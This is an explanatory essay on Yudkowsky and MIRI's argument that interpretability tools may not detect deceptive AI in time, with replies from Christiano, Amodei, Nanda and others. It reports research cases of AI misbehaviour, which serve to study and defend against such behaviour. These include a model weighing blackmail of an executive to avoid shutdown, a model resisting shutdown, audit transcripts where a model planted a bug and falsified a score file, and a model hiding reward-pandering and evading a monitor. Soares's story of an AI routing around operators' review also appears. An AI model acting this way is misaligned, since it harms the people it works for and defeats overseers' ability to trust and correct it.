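# Eliezer Yudkowsky and MIRI on why interpretability may not catch deceptive AI in time

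## The argument in outline and the terms it uses

Interpretability research tries to work out what a trained AI system is computing by examining its internal numbers as well as its outputs. Many people who worry about advanced AI hope that it will one day expose a system that behaves well in tests while pursuing other aims. Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, expect this hope to fail. They think that the tools will come too late, that developers would not learn from a warning how to build a safe system, and that training a system against such warnings will partly select for thoughts the tools miss.

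Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. Its first aim was to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years he had decided that such an AI would not share human values by default, and the institute turned to what is now called alignment, which means getting a very capable AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. By 2020 MIRI's leaders had come to doubt that their research, or anyone's, would succeed in time. From 2023 they put much of their effort into warning the public and governments, and they now call for a halt to AI development until someone has solved alignment.

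The argument about interpretability appears in *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022), which Yudkowsky posted on June 5, 2022, on LessWrong, a community blog that grew out of his essays. *AGI Ruin* makes 43 numbered points about why he expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities at or above the human level, to kill everyone. He introduced them as "a poorly organized list of individual rants". Items 25 to 33 deal with looking inside AI systems.

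### The terms

A modern AI system is a neural network, a long series of arithmetic operations with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. A training procedure, not a programmer, sets these numbers by repeatedly adjusting them in whatever direction lowers a score called the loss or raises one called the reward. In ordinary training, the score depends only on what the network outputs, not on why it produces those outputs.

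*Deceptive alignment* is when an AI system behaves as its developers want during training and testing because doing so serves different aims, which it would act on later. For example, a system that aims to copy itself to outside computers might first do careful, honest work for a year because its developers would retrain it if it did anything else. Getting a date wrong or flattering users does not make a chatbot deceptively aligned, because neither involves behaving well as a means to some other end.

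*Activations* are the numbers a network computes internally while it processes an input. They change with every word, unlike the parameters, which stay the same from one question to the next. Most interpretability work looks at activations. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives an example. Language models at the time tended to answer that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, had recorded which texts made each activation position in a small model, Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, respond most strongly, and had trained a second AI to summarise the results in English. When they asked the model which number was bigger, some of the positions that responded most strongly, especially on the word "bigger", had summaries about the September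 11 attacks, dates and Bible verses. In dates and verse numbers, 9.11 comes after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed those activations, the model gave the right answer.

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to detect one property from a model's activations. To build one for lying, they run the model on many honest and dishonest statements, record the activations *a*, and fit weights *w* and a constant *b* so that the sum *w·a + b* is positive for the lies and negative for the honest statements. With three activations of 0.9, 0.1 and −0.4, weights of 2, 0 and −1, and a constant of −1, the sum is 1.2, so the probe classifies the statement as a lie. Real models have thousands of activations at each layer. A probe picks up anything that correlates with the label in its training examples, whether or not the model itself uses it.

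A *chain of thought* is the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer, which people or other models can read. Asked for 17 × 24, a model may first write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, and then answer 408. In *Won’t there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, from the same supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares treat chains of thought in English as one place where warning signs can appear. A *detector* is anything that scores a model's internal state or its reasoning for signs of misaligned thinking, such as a probe or a program that monitors chains of thought.

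Yudkowsky's argument is about using these tools to detect deception, but they have other uses. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, also mentions explaining decisions when the law requires it, and helping biologists understand the patterns in DNA and protein data that AI predicts well.

### Why good behaviour does not settle what a system wants

Yudkowsky starts from the gap between the score used in training and what training produces. Natural selection optimized our ancestors only for reproductive fitness, yet it produced humans, who invented contraception. He takes this as the only known case of an optimizing process producing general intelligence, and concludes that training on a score does not by itself make a system pursue that score. Item 17 in MIRI's copy of the list makes the broader claim that developers have no general method for giving a system a particular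 inner property or verifying that it is there. They can shape and check outward behaviour, but a system with the wrong aims might be producing that behaviour deliberately to fool them.

Item 31 applies this to testing. An AI that understands its own situation can choose its visible outputs to influence the people watching, so nobody can rely on those outputs to learn anything the AI might want to hide, including how capable it is and whether it understands its situation.

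Item 31 is at its strongest for a system that can tell which situations are tests and hardly ever slips. Suppose a tester thinks a system is equally likely to be honest or deceptively aligned, and that either kind would pass every test. Passing rules out systems that misbehave openly, but the odds between honest and deceptive stay even however many tests the system passes. If the deceptive kind instead slips at random in one test out of a hundred, it gets through a hundred tests only about 37 percent of the time, and a clean record raises the tester's confidence in honesty from 50 to about 73 percent. Behavioural tests therefore still provide some evidence about clumsier systems.

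Yudkowsky does not expect people to learn enough from the clumsier systems. In item 13 he asks when AIs would first try to look aligned in order to deceive their programmers, relative to the other alignment problems of a superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability). Knowing nothing else, he guesses that this deception falls in the middle of the order, so about half of those problems would first appear in systems that already have a reason to hide them. This estimate assumes ignorance, and evidence about the real order could raise or lower it a lot. He grants that researchers could deliberately produce such problems early and study them. For this to help enough, they would have to foresee all the dangerous ones, succeed in producing them, and find solutions that still work in far more capable later systems.

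If behaviour cannot show whether a system is deceptively aligned, the obvious next step is to look at the computation that produces the behaviour. A deceptively aligned system and an honest one may give identical answers for different reasons, and that difference ought to exist somewhere in the activations. Interpretability is therefore the most direct answer to items 17 and 31, and both would lose most of their force if it worked well enough and soon enough.

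### The claims about interpretability

Four items in that part of MIRI's copy carry the case against relying on it:

- Item 25: researchers have no idea what is going on inside these huge arrays of numbers, and graphs of where a network focuses its attention do not answer whether it was planning to kill them.
- Item 26: to learn that a medium-strength system is planning to kill people is not to learn how to build a stronger one that isn't.
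- Item 27: optimizing a system against a detector of unaligned thoughts favours more aligned thoughts in part, and in part unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect.
- Item 33: the thoughts may be so alien that they would not translate into human terms even if people could get at them.

Most of the other items there concern a separate difficulty, that people cannot check all the plans of a system smarter than they are or predict how its outputs will affect the world. Item 32 is somewhat relevant to chains of thought, because Yudkowsky says there that words expose only a surface layer of human thinking.

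The four claims are less dependent on one another than their order suggests. Someone who thinks item 25 is out of date still has to answer item 26. Item 27 applies only if interpretability has had some success, because a detector must pick up something real before training can make it less reliable. So progress in interpretability weakens item 25 but makes item 27 a more practical concern.

### How much Yudkowsky is claiming

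Yudkowsky does not claim that alignment is impossible, though the tone of his list can suggest it. In the preamble to *AGI Ruin*, he writes that people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, with all the simple ideas that turn out to work. He compares this to a small change in neural network design. For decades, most networks passed their signals through a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve whose slope is never more than 1/4. Training sends corrections back through every layer, and ten such slopes in a row cut a correction to less than a millionth of its size (leaving aside the parameters in between). The ReLU, which later replaced the sigmoid, is the larger of *x* and 0. Its slope is exactly 1 for positive inputs, and it works much better. It is trivial to write down but took decades to find and popularise. Yudkowsky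 expects people to face the first dangerous AI with alignment methods that are like the sigmoid, before they have found the simple ones that work.

Yudkowsky argues that two constraints make the difficulty of alignment lethal. One is that alignment has to work on the "first critical try", the first time anyone runs a system capable of killing everyone, because nobody would be left to learn from a failure. The other is a deadline, since he supposes that two years after the leading developer has a system able to destroy the world, five others will have one too. He says that with a century and unlimited retries, none of the difficulties on his list would be beyond human science and engineering, though either constraint alone would still be a terrible challenge by historical standards.

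Yudkowsky also sets a low standard for success. He would accept a powerful AGI that carried out some major engineering task with a less than fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people. He doesn't ask for proofs, or for an AI that matches human values exactly.

Yudkowsky's claim is a forecast about timing and about how well methods carry over, so evidence from present systems bears on it only indirectly. It is compatible with an interpretability method that works perfectly in fifty years, and with one that works today on small models but fails on the first dangerous one. Yudkowsky and Soares nonetheless describe themselves in *If Anyone Builds It* as fans of interpretability. They say that a decade earlier they urged a major foundation to spend a billion dollars on it if the foundation could find a way, and that they would give the same advice today. Yudkowsky also applauded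 the 9.9 demonstration.

### What members of DeepMind's alignment team thought in 2022

Two months after the list appeared, eight members of the alignment team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, rated its items from "agree" to "disagree" and added anonymous comments. They spoke for themselves, not for the company. *DeepMind Alignment Team on Threat Models and Plans* (Vika, 2022) lists the results under August 12. Vika is the forum name of Victoria Krakovna, the DeepMind research scientist who ran the survey. The table counts only ratings that came with a written comment, so its rows do not add up to eight.

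| Item | Claim in short | Ratings with a comment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 17 | No general way to instil or verify inner properties | 1 agree, 2 mostly agree, 2 mostly disagree |
| 25 | Nobody knows what is going on inside | 1 agree, 2 mostly agree, 1 unclear |
| 26 | A warning is not a remedy | 4 mostly agree |
| 27 | Optimizing against a detector degrades it | 1 agree, 1 mostly agree, 1 not sure |
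| 31 | Behaviour cannot reveal what an AI wants to hide | 3 agree, 1 unclear |
| 33 | The AI's thoughts are alien | 1 agree, 2 unclear, 1 disagree |

The comments show more disagreement than the ratings do. On item 25, the person who agreed outright also said the field had advanced more than they expected in 2017, and the one who chose "unclear" thought better understanding was achievable and doubted only whether it would come in time. All four who commented on item 26 accepted it as worded but resisted what it seemed to imply. One hoped to use interpretability for oversight during development, to prevent the medium-strength system with murderous plans from arising. Another thought conclusive proof of such plans in an existing prototype would transform the debate among laboratories and governments. On item 27, one member called the wording misleading because it suggests that developers will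 certainly end up with the deceptive model, when it is unclear which kind they would get. Another was unsure how much of a problem the effect would be in practice.

On item 31, one participant agreed and pointed out that interpretability tools would free people from having to rely on behaviour. The one who answered "unclear" said the answer depends on how well the system understands its situation.

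The survey group was small. Krakovna noted that people often agreed with an argument as stated but disagreed about how much risk it implied, and that the survey should have scored the two separately. Some participants worked from short summaries. The label for item 25, "Real interpretability is out of reach", is a stronger claim than Yudkowsky's own text, which describes what researchers understood in 2022. Krakovna later wrote that she expected the overall pattern to hold for the current team, perhaps with some drift towards disagreement, but she had not repeated the survey.

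The participants listed possible implications for their own work, including doing more interpretability research and running experiments to find out how much selection for undetectability happens as systems become more capable.

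## Whether interpretability can read an AI's plans in time

In September 2021, nine months before he posted his list, Yudkowsky answered questions in an online chat with invited guests, nearly all of them anonymous. The transcript was published as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*. When a guest asked about the growth of the AI safety field, he called most of its work fake, pointless or predictable. He made an exception for Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, who had begun one of the first systematic attempts to work out what the parts of a neural network do. Yudkowsky said Olah was at least on a path to something important, but would get "far too little done far too late". He predicted that researchers facing an AGI they could not align would have an interesting picture of the attention in layer 47 when they needed to know whether the AGI was plotting to kill them.

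Attention is the step in which a language model, while processing one word, draws information from earlier words. A plot of attention might show that when the model processed "she", it drew mostly on "Marie". The plot would not show what the model then did with that information, or why. Item 25 draws the same contrast between where a model's attention goes and what the model is doing.

Yudkowsky makes three claims, any of which could be true without the others. He thinks interpretability tools reveal small details, such as which word a model attended to, but not larger ones, such as what it is planning. He also thinks AI capabilities grow faster than the tools improve. In item 33, he adds that an AI's thoughts may themselves be alien, and his example in MIRI's copy is the language model GPT-3.

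The claim about speed came up when a guest objected that people solve big problems by solving many small ones. Yudkowsky did not dispute this, but he suspected that the guest expected AGI later and thought alignment easier than he did. He said he valued decades of incremental work no less than the guest did, but he didn't expect to have that much time.

Yudkowsky touched on alien concepts in an exchange with Steve Omohundro, who hoped to constrain AI systems with mathematical proofs. He thought that even if some new kind of machine learning produced tidy symbolic representations instead of arrays of numbers, they would come without comments and would not match the categories people use. Reading them would be like reading a stranger's code with the variable names stripped out, but harder, because the code was at least written by a human.

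Interpretability researchers did not claim to have solved the problem. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US president in a briefing that recent advances had resolved the "black box" nature of AI models. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* recounts that researchers at the leading laboratories publicly rejected this claim, including Neel Nanda, who runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind.

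### A bet on what researchers will decode

Yudkowsky has put a version of his doubts on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events. In *By the end of 2026, will we have transparency into any useful internal pattern…*, he asks whether anyone will by then have decoded something inside a large language model whose meaning would have been unfamiliar to AI and cognitive science in 2006. He picked 2006 as an arbitrary point before the rise of deep learning, the training of many-layered networks that produced today's models.

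His main example of what does not count is a well-known experiment on a small language model, GPT-J-6B. Researchers reported that they had found where the model stored the Eiffel Tower's location, and they changed it to Rome. When asked how to get to the tower from Berlin, the altered model gave directions to Rome. Programmers in earlier decades could have written the same fact by hand as `in(Eiffel-Tower, Rome)`. The way the model composed the directions might have been new, but the researchers did not decode it.

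Even the simple part is less certain than it looked. Nanda told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in July 2025 that the edit may have left the old fact in place and added a stronger one. If a user tells the edited model that they love the Eiffel Tower and then asks where Barack Obama was born, it answers "Rome."

Map coordinates would not count either, nor would linear regression or the nearest-neighbour method, which classifies a new case by its resemblance to old ones. None of these techniques could hold a realistic conversation or invent a good joke. Language models can, so Yudkowsky infers that they contain something else, and he expects nobody to have any idea what it is by the deadline. Goodfire, an interpretability company, reports in *the world inside neural networks* that language models represent days of the week and months as circular loops, and the years of history as a smooth curve.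 Such findings would probably fail his test too, because people were drawing time as a circle long before 2006.

Yudkowsky is the sole judge, so the traders are predicting both how the research will turn out and how he will rule. In May 2026 they put the chance of a yes at 26 percent.

That price is weak evidence about catching deceptive systems, because the question counts only discoveries that would have been unfamiliar in 2006. If researchers decoded a plan to blackmail an executive, it would not count, because blackmail was already a familiar concept. Yet the complaint in item 25 is that nobody can see this kind of thing. The bet bears more on item 33. If the deadline passes without a yes, the outcome would not show whether these models contain little alien thought or the tools cannot detect it.

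### Replies about timing

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano answered *AGI Ruin* in 2022 with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. Yudkowsky had praised him in 2021 as one of the few people even trying to have foundational ideas, but added that the ideas were all wrong. Christiano agreed that interpretability is hard and that many people are too optimistic about it. But he thought Yudkowsky was mostly ignorant of the state of the field and far too confident, and wrote that he might have sympathised with a more moderate version of the same pessimism. He also objected that Yudkowsky reasons from a flaw in one proposal to the failure of a whole line of research, when future researchers can change the details until something works.

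His main reply on timing is that AI systems will do useful alignment work before they are catastrophically dangerous. They will make small contributions at first, suggesting ideas, finding problems with those ideas and proposing fixes. By the time they can double the pace of AI research in general, he expects them to greatly speed up alignment research too.

Christiano concedes that this does not make the problem go away. Suppose that without AI help, a reliable way to detect deception is ten years off and a system able to kill everyone is five years off. If AI assistants make both kinds of research five times faster, the detector takes two years and the dangerous system takes one, so the dangerous system still arrives first. For the detector to arrive first, the assistants would have to speed up alignment research more than capabilities research, or developers would have to devote a larger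 share of the assistants' work to alignment.

It also matters whether people could trust what the assistants produce. Christiano says checking work is much easier than producing it in virtually every field. When a guest made a similar suggestion in 2021, Yudkowsky answered that a superintelligence could argue people into falsehoods, so they would need some reason to trust it before reading its arguments. The guest meant weaker systems that automate only tasks people already know how to check. Yudkowsky replied that this would take about fifty years longer than the easy way, and that somebody else would take the easy way. He did not say it would be unsafe. So the two sides are closer on whether careful use of weak AI is possible than on whether anyone will have time for it.

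On item 33, Christiano thinks it is plausible that AI systems will learn much of how to think by predicting humans. He says the question is very unclear and calls Yudkowsky's confidence about it wild.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei accepted that there is "a race between interpretability and model intelligence". He wrote that Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He would also bet strongly that within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035, it would work like a medical scan and diagnose faults in even very advanced AI. But he thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. If it did, and the scan took as long as he expected, the AI would arrive at least three years before the scan.

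Amodei thinks even partial progress in the race is useful, because each advance lets people find more faults. He asked for more researchers, and for export controls on chips to China, which he thought could give democracies a lead of a year or two to use for interpretability work. Anthropic had already identified over 30 million concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, using a sparse autoencoder, which looks for combinations of activations that each represent one concept. He guessed that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, and 30 million is about 3 percent of a billion.

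Those maps have since come to look somewhat less promising. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, a history of the field, teams that mapped the same AI reported different results, and a feature that seemed to mean "God" could respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text, or even to unrelated text. Attempts to use the maps for lie detection generally did no better than simpler methods.

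Nanda told Wiblin that he no longer saw a path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AIs are thinking before competition pushes companies to deploy human-level or superhuman ones. He now wants to combine several imperfect safeguards, including interpretability, so that one catches what another misses. In Wiblin's summary, identifying 90 percent of a model's concepts 90 percent of the time should help people manage. That is a reasonable hope if the misses are random, but Wiblin also raised with him the worry that the deception might be in the part nobody understands.

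Nanda's own team has had success with very simple methods. In one case, a model seemed to resist being shut down while it worked through some maths problems, which looked like self-preservation. The researchers read its chain of thought and found that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they told it that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the problems, the resistance dropped to zero.

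A chain of thought can also be misleading. Nanda described models that were asked whether magnesium has a bigger atomic number than aluminium, and then whether aluminium has a bigger one than magnesium. Sometimes they answered yes to both and wrote a plausible justification each time, without mentioning the order. He thinks it is more useful to ask whether a model could do something hard, such as sabotaging code or escaping, without writing down any of its reasoning. He considers the ability to read this reasoning extraordinarily convenient, but fragile.

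### Reading the words a model does not write

The layer-47 remark now has a more direct answer than it did in 2021. In July 2026 Anthropic researchers published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduces the Jacobian lens, a tool for finding words a model is disposed to output but has not output.

Each layer of a language model reads a long list of activations and adds to it, and after the last layer a fixed step turns the list into a score for every word in the model's vocabulary. The researchers calculated how a small change in the activations at a given layer would alter the final list, both at the same point in the text and at every later point. They averaged the results over a thousand texts to remove the peculiarities of any one text, which gave one matrix, *J*, for each layer. To read a set of activations *h*, they compute *J·h* and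 apply the model's own final step. The highest-scoring words are those that the activations tend to make the model say, either at that point in the text or later. For example, when they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted, while the lens showed "halfway" and "done".

They then tried the lens on a scenario designed to elicit blackmail from a model. Sonnet 4.5 plays an assistant with access to a company's email. It learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to decommission the assistant that day. Before the model had written anything, the lens showed "leverage" and the beginning of the word "blackmail" as the model read about the affair, and "threat", "survival" and "shutdown" as it read about the decommissioning.

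The lens also showed "fake" and "fictional", so the researchers tested whether the model was behaving well because it had noticed the test. They removed the directions for 28 such words and word fragments from its activations. They ran the model 180 times with the change and 180 times without, spread evenly over six versions of the scenario. With the change, the share of runs in which the model said the scenario was a test fell from 71 to 3 percent, and the number in which it attempted blackmail rose from 0 to 13, or 7 percent.

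In most of the altered runs the model still refused, often on the grounds that blackmail is wrong whatever its own situation, so noticing the test accounts for only part of its good behaviour. Removing 28 directions may also have disturbed more than the model's belief about being tested. Even so, watching only the unaltered model would have shown zero attempts in 180 runs and missed the tendency. Yudkowsky warns about this limit of judging an AI by its behaviour in item 31, and here an internal tool helped to expose the problem.

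Anthropic also applied the lens to transcripts from its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. In one, the model failed to find a bug in some software, so it planted one and presented it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" at the comma where the model changed course, and then "fake" on the word "add", before anything in the model's text suggested deception. In another, the model raised a performance score by editing the file that held it, and the lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed the false values. A careful reader of the model's actions could have caught both cases. The lens adds evidence that the model registered that it was faking, which helps to tell a deliberate act from a mistake.

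A hidden aim is harder to detect when the model shows no misbehaviour. Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to believe that the programs which score AI answers during training have fixed biases, such as giving recipes higher scores if they include chocolate. The model learned to pander to these biases and to hide that it was doing so. In an auditing game, one group planted a flaw of this kind in a model and several teams tried to find it. Amodei reports that multiple teams succeeded, some with help from interpretability tools. Unlike an auditor of a new model, the teams knew that there was a flaw to find.

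The later researchers applied the Jacobian lens to the same model. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 words as the model began to answer, even for a question like 17 times 23. In a comparison model without the hidden aim, neither word appeared on any prompt. The two words clearly distinguished the models, but the researchers knew which words to count. Someone who didn't know would have had to pick them out of a list that also contained "chat", "assistant" and "bot".

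*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* also reports results for a model that MacDiarmid and colleagues had trained to cheat on programming tasks. They first had it read invented documents about ways to cheat, then rewarded it on real tasks. On 40 ordinary programming requests, the lens showed words such as "secretly" and "trick" in the cheating model and almost none in a clean one. But these words already appeared after the model had only read the documents, before any reward for cheating. This is another reason for caution, because the lens may have been picking up, at least in part, what the model had read about rather than what it intended to do.

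The lens shows which concepts are active but not how they are related, so "leverage" and "executive" could come from a plan to blackmail someone or from a worry that somebody else will. Some of its readings make no sense to the researchers. They do not claim that all scheming would pass through the part of the model the lens reads, and they warn that a well-practised bad habit might bypass that part.

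These results count against the claim that tools answer only small questions, because in a few staged cases the lens has shown a current model weighing blackmail before it acted. The results also give Christiano some support on item 33, since at least part of this model's strategic reasoning was in ordinary human words. But they cannot settle that item, because the lens can name only concepts that have a single word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary. An alien concept would show up as a jumble of half-related words or not at all.

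### The shortage of known cases

To measure how often a deception detector misses, researchers have to test it on cases where they already know whether the system is being deceptive. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that nobody has enough such cases for strategic deception, the kind that matters most, in which a system tries to give someone a false belief to bring about some outcome. All three work at Google DeepMind and would like such detectors to succeed.

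Part of the difficulty is that much deceptive behaviour needs no strategy. An opossum plays dead by instinct, whereas a poker player bluffs to change what the opponent believes. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably closer to the opossum.

Other cases are harder to classify. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications for a second copy of itself, which made the decision. The rewards favoured certain nationalities, and a monitor penalised summaries that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured countries more critically, which got past the monitor. It may have been deliberately hiding information, or just have acquired a habit of describing some applicants harshly. Until researchers know which, they can't say whether a good detector should flag the behaviour.

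Researchers often get around a model's usual honesty by putting it in a fictional scenario, which makes it unclear whether the model is deceiving anyone or only playing a part. A prompt can also change what the model believes, so that it sincerely makes a statement that looks like a lie. The blackmail experiment had a version of this problem, because the unaltered model usually recognised the scenario as a test.

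To be 95 percent confident that a detector misses fewer than one case of strategic deception in a hundred, researchers would need to see it catch about 300 known cases in a row, and those cases would have to resemble later ones. Anthropic's 2027 goal of detecting most model problems faces the same obstacle, because nobody can work out what share of problems the tools catch without a way to count the ones they miss.

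Smith and colleagues consider several ways around the shortage. They accept labels taken from a model's chain of thought as sound for current models but doubt that these will always be enough. Training a model to deceive doesn't establish what it believes or wants. A detector built on simple lies might also work on strategic deception, but researchers would need examples of it to check. In the meantime, they can change one detail of a scenario at a time, such as what the model thinks its user already knows, and see whether the deception changes. If it does, that is some evidence that the deception is strategic, though each case needs its own investigation.

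## What finding a deceptive system would let people do

Suppose the tools arrive in time, and researchers can show that a medium-strength system is planning to kill people. In item 26, Yudkowsky argues that this discovery would not show anybody how to build a stronger system without such plans. He also writes that if DeepMind refused to run the system, Facebook AI Research would destroy the world two years later. A way to repair the system would answer the first point, but the problem of competition would remain unless rivals also stopped or governments made them stop.

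### Why a warning may not lead to a repair

Yudkowsky expects that training a system until it stops misbehaving, the obvious response to a warning, would fail. He explains why in item 14 of MIRI's copy of the list. He has in mind an AI deciding whether to overpower its makers now or wait another month and grow stronger. An AI can weigh that choice in earnest only once it expects to win, and by then a wrong choice would be too dangerous to allow. Researchers can stage an imitation of the choice earlier, with a weaker system, and train it not to try to overpower them. Yudkowsky predicts that this would produce "local patches", changes to the particular thoughts that came up in the staged case, which would almost certainly break in a far smarter system that thinks very different thoughts.

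For example, developers might run the blackmail scenario many times and penalise every threat. The model could learn not to harm people, or it could learn only not to threaten executives by email. It would pass the staged tests either way, and the difference would appear only when it had a new kind of opportunity to harm people. Item 14 predicts the narrow lesson but cites no experiment to support this.

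*Deep Deceptiveness* (Soares, 2023) tells a story about how such patches could fail. Soares wrote it after talking to researchers at large laboratories who seemed to think that simply training AI not to be deceptive had a decent chance of working. In the story, an AI is designing a bacterium with a diamond-like shell and sends lists of experiments to a laboratory that people run. Its developers have trained it against deception, so it has internal mechanisms that cut off any thought leading that way. Deception comes back in roughly these steps:

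1. The AI notices that the laboratory takes longer to start when the instructions are longer. The operators are reading the long lists, and they throw many of them out. The developers have kept the rejected lists out of the AI's memory, so it sees only the delays.
2. From those delays it estimates a chance of more than one percent that its next list, the longest yet, will lock up the laboratory for 200 years. Its training has taught it to avoid accidents on that scale, so it investigates.
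3. It finds that the delays also depend on how novel the instructions are and on what sort of questions the operators asked that day. Its next thoughts would be about the operators' review, and the mechanisms cut them off.
4. A part of the AI that monitors its thinking registers only that some work has stalled. It tries a method that has solved other problems, and translates this one into an abstract network of points and weighted links. The operators become points, and the weights represent how carefully each of them checks.
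5. A search of the network finds a solution, which is to wait for a particular weekday and send the long list after a dozen or so much smaller requests.

The AI now has a plan for getting past review, without ever having had a thought of the kind its training had suppressed. The suppression mechanisms had never operated on abstract networks, and extending them to such networks might damage the AI's ability to play strategy games or route traffic through a computer network. When the AI translates the solution back into its original terms, it discovers that it cannot think normally about some topics, and it sets out to fix this as a fault.

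Soares argues that deceiving the operators really would help the AI achieve its objectives, so an AI that is good at finding useful facts will keep getting chances to discover this. General skills, such as looking at a problem from another angle, can grow gradually on harmless tasks and then produce a deceptive plan the first time the AI combines them in a certain way. Developers might therefore find it easy to make a young AI non-deceptive, but their success would be little evidence of how the same AI would behave once it had matured.

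He sees at least two ways out. Developers could build an AI whose goals deception would not actually serve. Or they could ensure that it never combines its skills to deceive, which would require noticing when harmless-looking thoughts were starting to add up to deception. He imagines operators approving in advance which domains the AI may think in, and a large staff reviewing each clever new combination that sharply raises its predicted success. This would be interpretability work, but far harder than detecting a lie.

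Soares calls the story fanciful and expects real AI thoughts to be stranger and harder to read. Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, who commented on a draft, asked why the AI would take such an elaborate route when a more mundane one might get around the blocks. Soares accepted that as a fair question. Xu also thought that people who want non-deceptive AI mostly hope to train it to report its own internals faithfully, not just to penalise deception. Soares answered that shallow training in honest reporting would have a similar problem, because the honesty would not keep up with the AI's abilities.

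In the story, an AI misleads people while a detector of deceptive thoughts registers nothing. The AI isn't deceptively aligned in the usual sense, since it hasn't been behaving well as a cover for other aims. Something like the story has happened in a much simpler setting. *Thoughts On (Solving) Deep Deception*, a response to Soares, recounts how the computer scientist Charles Ofria tried in 2000 to limit how fast simulated organisms could copy themselves. After each mutation, he measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and deleted it if it copied faster than its parent. The organisms, which had no thoughts to read, evolved to stop copying themselves during the test and start again afterwards. But his test selected for this behaviour directly, so the case does not show that an AI would reach deception by recombining innocent skills.

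Yudkowsky and Soares return to the problem in their 2025 book, which covers interpretability in a chapter called "An Alchemy, Not a Science", according to *Resources for Chapter 11* in its online supplement. Another page of the supplement, *Why not just read the AI’s thoughts?*, compares deception with hallucination, in which language models confidently make up answers. Engineers know that models hallucinate, but they can't identify exactly which mechanisms cause it or remove them. Yudkowsky and Soares expect deception to be even harder to remove. They grant that alarms might help engineers who had designed an AI from a mature theory of intelligence, because those engineers could trace an alarm to a flaw and fix it. In a third page, *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, they say interpretability has achieved less than one-thousandth of the understanding that Deep Blue's builders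 had of their chess program, though they did not calculate the figure.

Some diagnoses have already led to repairs. Nanda's team concluded that a model resisting shutdown was confused about its instructions, and clearer instructions ended the resistance. When Transluce suppressed activations linked to dates and Bible verses, a model correctly compared 9.9 with 9.11. Both repairs corrected a mistake without changing the model's aims, but Item 26 is about a system whose aims are the problem.

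### Replacing the goal

In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth (2022) proposes a way to replace a system's aim, which he calls "Just Retarget the Search". It resembles changing the destination in a car's navigation system and leaving the route-finding alone. Wentworth assumes that the AI has an internal concept of something people would want it to aim for, such as what its user intends. He also assumes that it contains a general-purpose search process, a part that can take almost any goal and work out how to reach it. Researchers would use interpretability tools to find both, then rewire the search to aim at the concept.

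If this worked, it would answer the technical half of item 26, because researchers could use the tools that exposed a bad goal to find where to put a better one. Wentworth says they would probably have to write the target in the AI's own internal concepts and repeat the rewiring throughout training to keep a misaligned system from forming. They would still have to choose the right target, and he doesn't consider the method robust enough to try on a superintelligence.

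In the comments on Wentworth's proposal, Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, doubted that the systems people should worry about would contain such a search. He argued that a model that can perform only 10^15 operations cannot compare 10^100 plans. It might generate ten plans, or a million, and choose the best, but the result would then depend mostly on which plans it generated, and changing the goal would not change how it generates them. Another commenter gave the example of the chess program Stockfish. If someone changed its goal to having as many pawns as possible, its shortcuts for judging whether a move helps to win would no longer be useful.

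Wentworth replied that some shortcuts work for many goals. In a maze, a program can ignore the walls and use the straight-line distance as a guide, whatever the start and finish. He also cited a colleague who had found housing for 13 people at two days' notice, set moderation rules for a website and organised April Fools' jokes, as evidence that something in the colleague's mind could take on new goals. Shah came to accept that an AI might be built this way, and saw no strong reason why retargeting would fail on such an AI. He still expected real systems to be more specialised, and he prefers methods that can use weaker tools. If two AIs debate in front of a human judge, for instance, one could point out that the other is thinking about making pathogens, even if nobody can find the other's goal.

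Soares expects the first AI minds to have no clearly separate goal that people could replace. In MIRI's *What I mean by “alignment is in large part about making cognition aimable at all”* (2023), he describes these minds as a tangle of makeshift parts. Their eventual behaviour, he writes, depends on how they resolve their internal conflicts when they reflect on themselves. A full superintelligence probably would have something like a "goal slot", but he writes that by then it would not let anyone change the goal.

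Wentworth had anticipated an AI with no retargetable search, and suggested that it might not be very dangerous. Soares disagrees with him most sharply on this point. He thinks a messy mind could still steer the world towards a narrow set of outcomes, and that its behaviour would then look much like the pursuit of a goal. He says he wrote the post to clarify this view, not to argue for it. The Jacobian lens does not settle the question, because it shows which concepts are active in a model but not whether one part holds the model's goal.

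### Plans whose effects people cannot judge

Items 28 to 30 add a difficulty that would remain even if people could read every step of an AI's plan. An AI that is smarter than people in some domain considers options they do not, and its actions take effect in a world that nobody fully understands. If the plan relies on facts that only the AI has worked out, people cannot predict all its results from what they know. In a later item, Yudkowsky compares this to someone from the thirteenth century who could study the complete design of an air conditioner and still not see why the air comes out cold.

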